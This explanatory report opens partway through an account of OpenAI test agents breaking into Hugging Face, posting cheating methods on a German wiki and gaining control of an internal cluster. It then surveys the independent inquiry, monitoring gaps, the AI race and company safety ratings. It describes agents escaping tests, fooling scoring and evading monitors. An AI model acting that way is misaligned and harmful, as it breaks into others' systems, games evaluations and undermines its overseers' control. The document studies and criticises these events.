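| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
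| 5 July | After an outage caused by the agents, OpenAI opens a security incident and begins repairs |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an AI agent |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
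| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its role publicly |

The decision of 27 June is more excusable than it seems in hindsight. The test measured how well models could hack, so staff expected to see hacking and may have taken the alert as a normal result of the test. That excuse is much weaker for 5 July, because by then the agents had knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services and responders had found signs that the agents controlled it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests two days later. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, called the continued testing "reckless", according to Deccan Chronicle.

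OpenAI's message of 17 July suggests that it really didn't know it was responsible, since a company that knew would hardly have asked the victim about its own data. The message is also embarrassing, because the agents had finished with Hugging Face four days earlier, and Hugging Face had already stopped them without OpenAI's help. Once OpenAI's staff made the connection, they told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next, whereas the company never announced the 2023 breach.

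The first public account was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, without mentioning any earlier warning. At a conference on 5 August, the company described what the agents had been doing since May. Based on that account, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff had failed to notice the activity for weeks. The technical report, published three weeks later, was the first to disclose that one team had noticed it in May and that others had decided in June to let a test run.

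### Warnings that did not reach the leaders

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the restart happened because the leaders of the July response did not know about the agents' unauthorized messaging or understand its significance. But the responders of 27 June had already linked their alert to that messaging. So at least two groups inside the company knew about the messaging, and what they knew did not reach the people who decided what to repair and when to resume.

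On the same day, OpenAI published a technical report saying that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response and a blog post saying that they "should" have. OpenAI was franker in the blog post, but neither document gives much of the reasoning behind the decisions to let the June test run and to restart in July. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the staff involved were overworked, lacked the authority to stop a test, or misjudged the situation, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

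The monitoring failure is harder to excuse. OpenAI already had automated monitors for its models' written reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It had a good reason to remove some protections, because a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which can alert staff without changing the score.

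OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat generous, since OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behavior after studying the incident. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June someone had an alert but did not act on it.

The company's choices in training and testing contributed too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it had sometimes rewarded models in training for completing tasks by unintended means. In the July tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have been impossible. OpenAI gave the agents very large amounts of computing time to keep trying. It says it is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken.

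### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published a 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

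OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions and their behavior, including one question that OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

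Within those limits, the access was good. It was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. With help, they read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI said it had not redacted. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming. However, OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact in October.

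The inquiry also corrected OpenAI's July statement that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring. About 700 agents took part. Within days of getting the records, outsiders found that OpenAI's first account had made the misbehavior look simpler than it was.

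The researchers acknowledged that they had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyze it, and that the agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, did most of the work, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

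The study's exclusions matter most for judging OpenAI. The researchers did not assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, how the behavior arose in training, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The study's dates also excluded the late May warning and the last days of the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, which continued until 19 July. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July, and the researchers' evidence supports that date. The boundary is sensible for a study of the attack, but it means that OpenAI is the source of almost everything the public knows about its conduct.

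### Criticism of the terms

*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage. The comparison is unfair because OpenAI handed over a great deal of evidence, though it fairly reflects that OpenAI was in charge. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them.

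METR partly concedes Krueger's point. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgment calls about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, repeats the report's view that the exercise set an "excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents.

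Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects the idea that trade secrets justify narrow access. Inspectors have access to nuclear plants and aircraft, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

Those inspectors have legal powers, however, and no rule obliged OpenAI to let anyone in. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The European Union requires companies to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty begins when a model goes on the market. The research model that did most of the damage never went on the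 market. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no American agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. Alabama's attorney general has since sent OpenAI a subpoena that could cover internal records METR had no right to demand.

OpenAI deserves some credit for letting researchers in when it could have kept them out. But its control over their access also let it decide which of its own decisions they would examine.

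### The German wiki

Doubts about OpenAI's openness grew in September, when Reuters reported an earlier episode. OpenAI's agents had spent about two months posting on a mostly abandoned German programming wiki, where they shared ways to cheat on tests. Outside researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. Blumenthal (2026), a letter from the senator to Altman, cites the researchers' view that the company knew about the activity by June.

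Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the wiki. It argued that the episode resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. This argument has some merit, because filling up a disused website is much less serious than breaking into a company. But Representative Pat Ryan said he and his colleague Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the July incident whether it knew of similar cases, and it had refused to answer. Fortune (2026) then reported traces of the agents on further websites.

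### Organizational failure or useful warning

Critics see the incident as a classic organizational failure, in which people at OpenAI had the relevant facts and the people in charge did not. Similarly, before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had warned about the seals that failed, but the officials who approved the launch never heard that the engineers had advised against it. People at OpenAI had already considered the danger. Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, told KQED that models hacking through the infrastructure around them was one of the topics they had worked on there. An OpenAI employee told Time, in a remark that Blumenthal quotes, that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

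On the more favorable reading, the incident was a contained warning, and OpenAI investigated it, published its findings and acted on them. OpenAI promised a technical report in July and delivered it in August, after CrowdStrike, a security company, helped check the findings. It paused some training and now requires monitoring in all tests in which models at least this capable can use tools. Responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The Next Web reports that OpenAI accepted a 20 percent increase in computing costs for the monitoring. OpenAI later let METR and Redwood staff test the monitoring for three weeks, and METR says they found new weaknesses.

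"Investigated" and "acted on" are fair descriptions, but "published" is only partly fair, given the wiki. "Contained" is the least accurate, because Hugging Face handled the containment on its own systems. By 19 July the agents had gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI's network, and Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes how little OpenAI has said about what followed. The record before 20 July fits the critics' reading much better than the favorable one, and most of the evidence for the favorable reading came afterwards.

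People who blame OpenAI draw opposite lessons about the danger. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf says that basic engineering practice could have "perfectly prevented" the incident, and that talk of machines going rogue lets the company avoid responsibility. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute similarly argues in Scientific American that OpenAI asked its models to hack, and they did. If they are right, OpenAI failed to take ordinary care that would have been enough to prevent the incident.

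Cotra disagrees. She told Axios that securing test environments is a "losing battle" if models keep the same motives while becoming more capable, and she wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. Khlaaf is probably right about the July incident, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring would have caught the agents in time. But Cotra is worried about later models, which might hide their reasoning better, so a fix that would have worked in July might not work on them.

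### Disclosures by Anthropic and others

Anthropic has reported comparable behavior. In April 2026 a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to escape an isolated system, and the model escaped, then went further than the researcher had asked. In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

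These disclosures make it harder to treat OpenAI as uniquely careless, but they do not excuse its handling of the warnings. A company still has to tell its incident leaders what its staff have seen, even if its rivals have the same problem. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, wrote in a post quoted by Platformer that no company has a robust solution and that Anthropic should respond as though its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

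## Companies founded to build AI more safely than their rivals

OpenAI was founded in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google, which owned DeepMind, whose own founders had worried about safety. Anthropic was founded in 2021 to build AI more safely than OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI followed in 2023 and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Pessimists see these foundings as one long episode in which each group of founders distrusted the existing companies and started another, and together they produced the race they had feared.

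### DeepMind and its sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, which most researchers then considered an eccentric goal. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Hassabis hoped that developers would slow down before reaching AGI. As late as 2022, he said on DeepMind's podcast that it might be best to pause as systems neared human ability and study them in detail.

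When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use. Google agreed, but never named the board's members, and according to press accounts the board met only once. DeepMind then spent years negotiating for more independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group to compete with ChatGPT, and in 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. DeepMind's founders were evidently serious about their conditions, but had no way to enforce them after the sale.

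### OpenAI's founding emails

Musk had invested in DeepMind and came to fear it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages between Musk and OpenAI's other founders. The collection is incomplete, because Musk's lawyers and OpenAI each released messages that helped their side, but the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit.

In May 2015 Sam Altman told Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he added that safety should be a first-class requirement. He planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. By February 2016 DeepMind was causing Musk "extreme mental stress", and he thought it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

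Within two years the founders distrusted one another as they had distrusted Hassabis. Musk wanted initial control of a planned for-profit version of OpenAI. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman reminded him by email that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which they all feared Hassabis might create, and said his terms would let him become the dictator himself. In the same email they told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive.

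In January 2018 Musk warned that OpenAI was certain to fail relative to Google. Brockman replied that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". But he proposed custom chips, a massive data center and growth from about 40 employees to 900 by the end of 2020. He thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years. That forecast was badly wrong, and it may have made the expansion seem safer than it was.

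OpenAI made a more formal promise in its charter that April. If another careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, asked who would judge those odds and decide which projects counted as careful. No rival is known to have received such help.

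### The exits of 2020 and 2021 and Anthropic's early restraint

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020. Several colleagues followed within months, including his sister Daniela and others who had worked on GPT-3, and together they founded Anthropic. In 2024 Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said that he and his colleagues had their own view of how to build AI carefully, and that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive. We can conclude from this that they lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, but we learn very little about what OpenAI did wrong in 2020.

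In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep its safety research from speeding up the release of dangerous technology. It said it generally did not publish research that made models more capable. It also said it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research, and had begun to release it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

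A month after Anthropic published these views, TechCrunch reported on a pitch to investors in which the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals on most common tests. Critics say Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that the company would never push the frontier. Its written commitments were narrower, so the accusation rests mostly on private conversations. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause under certain conditions. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a commentary on the industry, now calls the race between OpenAI and Anthropic the most pivotal in AI.

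### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He incorporated xAI the same month. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. He expected an AI curious about the universe to be safe because it would find humans interesting and keep them around. Nobody had tested this idea, and curiosity can lead to harm, as when researchers dissect mice. xAI released Grok four months after Musk announced the company. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported OpenAI's founders' complaint that he had told them they would fail and then "started a competitor".

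Sutskever promised that Safe Superintelligence would have a single product and would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. According to GZERO Media's *What is safe superintelligence*, he said the company would release nothing before a safe superintelligence and would stay out of the "competitive rat race".

Safe Superintelligence has mostly kept that promise so far. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported in July that the company had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or paper. One of its three founders had left for Meta. A new deal with the chipmaker Nvidia will give it about ten times as much computing power. But Sutskever said in November 2025 that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language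 model* (2026) reported in August that a first product might be near. The company publishes so little that few outsiders can tell whether safety has stayed ahead.

### The charge and the case for keeping a lead

Alexander says that in the early 2010s, people worried about alignment most wanted to avoid a race. DeepMind was the first big AI company, so the plan was to let it go slowly and get everything right. He argues that Musk wrecked that plan by founding OpenAI, and that every advance after that, even a harmless chatbot, brought dangerous AI closer and left less time to learn how to control it.

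Alexander also reconstructed the best case for going fast. Suppose that careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones. If they slow down now, researchers get two more years with weak models. If they keep the lead and slow down just before AI becomes dangerous, researchers get two more years with models close to the dangerous ones, which should teach them more. This requires the careful developers to keep their lead and then give it up when it is most valuable. Alexander doubted both. He wrote that several rivals had comparable systems within months of OpenAI's advances, so OpenAI had only moved everyone forward.

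Some of the responsibility lies with the pessimists themselves, because some of the people Yudkowsky urged to take the danger seriously responded by starting AI companies. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through a conference run by the institute that became MIRI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

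### The race to the top

Anthropic's reply starts from the same premise as Altman's 2015 email, that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does. If so, a careful person who stays out changes only who builds it. In *Core views*, Anthropic adds the scientific argument that some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers who avoid the frontier may study the wrong problems. Anthropic says that if alignment turns out to be practically impossible, its job will be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm, and a warning from a company that could have profited would be hard to dismiss.

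Dario Amodei calls the rest of the argument a "race to the top". A company adopts a good practice, customers and job applicants notice, and rivals copy it so as not to look worse. The first company then loses its advantage and has to find another improvement. Amodei's main example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic invested in it before it had commercial value, and he says other companies then did more of it. A leading company can also tell legislators which safeguards are practical. On this argument, competition spreads good practices whether or not Anthropic is unusually virtuous.

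In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, a set of notes on Anthropic's essay, Matuschak objects that the essay ignores incentives. Founders, funders and employees all gain if the company goes faster, and Anthropic does not explain why they would resist that incentive or why rivals would pay attention to its safety work. Amodei's later account of imitation answers the objection about rivals better than the one about going faster.

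### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the feared race to build AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winning team's AI succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, however careful the other teams were.

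In the model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its strategy alone.

When *µ* = 2, *e* = 1, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/2. Winning is worth *s* more than losing, so the cut brings an expected gain of *sε*/2. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = 2/*n*. Two teams would therefore choose complete safety. Five would choose a safety level of *s* = 0.4, leaving a 60 percent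 chance of disaster, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to cause a disaster by cutting its own safety.

The same paper's formulas give the chance of disaster when teams know more, or when they mind losing less:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent | 20 percent |
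| Only their own | 33 percent | 67 percent | 44 percent |
| Everyone's | 42 percent | 67 percent | 45 percent |

In such a race, knowing about their own or their rivals' capabilities increases the risk, because teams can tell when caution might make them lose. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that can see a close rival can't take many precautions without endangering its lead. Having more teams usually increases the risk too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams neglect safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

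Racing also lowers the racers' own expected payoffs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with a formula for each team's expected payoff. With two teams that know everything and *e* = 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.29. It would be 0.5 if both took full precautions, but neither team can bring that about alone.

### What the model leaves out

All the teams in the model have the same values, and none of them wants a disaster. They race anyway, so a founder's sincerity does not answer the charge. But giving every team the same values leaves out the main point of Anthropic's reply, that some companies are more careful than others. The number of teams is also fixed, so the model cannot be used to determine whether a new company adds a competitor or draws talent away from a worse one. The model includes no safety research for teams to share, and it assumes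 that a team can achieve complete safety by going slower, which Yudkowsky and Soares would say nobody can do with today's methods.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models teams that compete over many rounds, in which a team that skips precautions may be found out and lose its customers. In practice, governments can also intervene. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, after a similar directive to Anthropic.

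The finding about knowledge is the least secure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms find it harder to hold back if they can hide their capabilities. Not knowing a rival's capabilities may stop a team from reacting when the rival is close, but it also stops the team from checking whether the rival has kept an agreement. The paper also summarizes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that supports the pessimists' view about the number of firms. In that model, splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts them toward speed.

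Real people behave somewhat like the teams. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to what their opponent had just done and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. A laboratory game can't reproduce a chief executive's incentives, but the result still raises doubts about the race to the top, because the companies that most need to copy good practices may be the ones trying hardest to catch up.

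### Whether the race would have happened anyway

The premise that AI was coming regardless has some support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But the survey came ten years after DeepMind's founding and five after OpenAI's, and some of those projects may have been following their example. The origins of the technology are better evidence. In 2012, University of Toronto researchers built the neural network that started the current boom. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, so somebody would probably have built large language models without OpenAI.

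OpenAI's founders started the company because they distrusted Google, but its success with ChatGPT made Google less cautious. Google already had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT appeared and had kept it from the public, partly out of concern for its reputation. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and the company opened its own chatbot, Bard, to users within four months. Without that competition, Google might have released a chatbot later. The New York Times reported that Google also planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing products.

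The charge is also strong against xAI, a well-funded competitor that joined the race and has contributed few safety practices that others wanted to copy. Safe Superintelligence hasn't given its rivals any safety practices to copy or a product to compete with, but its plan to move as fast as possible in private could still make the race worse.

Anthropic's case is the hardest to judge. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made that company more careful, or only helped it move faster. Rivals copied one of Anthropic's practices. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. Anthropic deserves part of the credit, along with METR, which helped develop the idea, and the British government, which had asked companies for safety policies before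 its 2023 summit.

Companies can also lower their standards to match a rival's. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Some safety research has also sped up product development. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as alignment research, and it later made ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use. Anthropic acknowledges the debate over whether this was safety work and maintains that it was.

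Delaying a product costs a company much more than frameworks and research teams do. Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, and no rival did the same. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI's staff heard rumors that autumn that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and OpenAI's executives hurried to release ChatGPT first.

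## Scorecards and checks of company promises

The founders of each new company promised to be safer than the companies before it. Several groups have tried to check such promises by asking the same questions about every company. Critics can pick single episodes to suit their case, and these ratings help correct for that, but most of the answers come from the companies themselves.

### The White House commitments

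In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company has outsiders red team its models. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

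The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3, while Apple came last with 13.3. The top six companies, these four leaders plus Amazon and Meta, all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten. Part of the gap arises because the same commitments applied to very different businesses. Some of the ten hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

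Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results, and the lower figure fits the individual scores they report. Eleven companies scored zero, and the top three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each scored two out of three. A zero may only mean that a company disclosed nothing, since a company with good defences may keep them private to avoid helping thieves. But each of the three requirements had been publicly met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

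Wang and colleagues scored generously. They gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also contradicted it, and they ignored leaks and news reports. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organizations, and it would have kept that point even if its internal chatbot rules had leaked by the cutoff. Anthropic was the only company to get the point for detecting insider threats, and five months after the cutoff it excluded "sophisticated insiders" from its security standard. OpenAI ranked first, but its score doesn't reflect the computing power it promised its Superalignment team, because that promise was not among the eight they scored.

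A high score therefore shows little more than that a company documents its good practices. The low average is more informative because the companies chose the evidence, nearly all had at least 15 months to publish it, and they still documented only about half of what they had promised.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. They drew on news reports and outside test results as well as company documents, and sent every company a questionnaire. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai returned it.

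Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and David Krueger, who had reservations about METR's dependence on the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the six areas, using the American scale from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F.

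| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
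| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Every company did badly on "existential safety", which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

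The reviewers' specific complaints are more useful than the letter grades. No company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after "some period of broad internal use", which is late if the model might act against its own developer. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and at Google DeepMind it is unclear who could stop a release without the executives' consent. A company could fix the last two problems with little effort, so leaving them in place is fairly good evidence of carelessness by ordinary standards.

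Small changes between editions mean very little. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, OpenAI received a C+. Its grade fell to a C in a later edition, but its score dropped by only 0.03 points, and the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer in the meantime. xAI's drop from 1.17 to 0.65 is too large to explain that way. One of the new indicators covers serious incidents, and reviewers cited Grok's sexualized images of real people, including minors.

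### Agreement among the ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, rates companies mainly on their published safety policies. In 2025 it judged no company better than "weak". Its scores and the other two sets compare as follows:

| Company | White House study (evidence to end of 2024) | SaferAI (2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80 percent | 35 percent | 2.66 |
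| OpenAI | 83.3 percent | 33 percent | 2.28 |
| Google | 76.7 percent | 20 percent | 2.01 |
| Meta | 66.7 percent | 22 percent | 1.32 |
| xAI | Not included | 18 percent | 0.65 |

The rankings are similar. Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all three, and xAI comes last of these five wherever it appears. SaferAI put Google just below Meta because Google's policies contained few solid commitments, despite some good safety research. The scores differ far more than the rankings. OpenAI scored 83 percent in the White House study and 33 percent from SaferAI because the study checked whether a company had done something at all, while SaferAI rated how well it managed risk.

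The ratings also share material, which makes their agreement less impressive. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks, and it used AI Lab Watch's list of the companies' safety research. The institute's own reviewers did the grading, though.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a later SaferAI study, applied 65 weighted criteria to twelve companies' frameworks to assess what each framework commits its company to do. The commitments in the best-known framework changed two months later.

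### Anthropic's promise to pause

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was more explicit. If a model in training turned out to need better security than the company had, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

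Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from the measures it thinks the whole industry needs to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a very capable model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its serious competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Neither condition holds in the present race. A later version of the policy adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

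Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds had not produced the clear public alarm it had hoped for. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections that later models would need. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

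The old promise was weaker than many people thought. In a footnote to the 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". They say that before the 2026 change, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and might lower them if rivals had none, and that it now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

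Critics say that Anthropic's staff had described the promise very differently. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained it in a post called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone. One commenter recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company to the mast, and said that none of them had made the promise conditional on what rivals did. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. Mowshowitz reports that many close observers consider the change a broken commitment.

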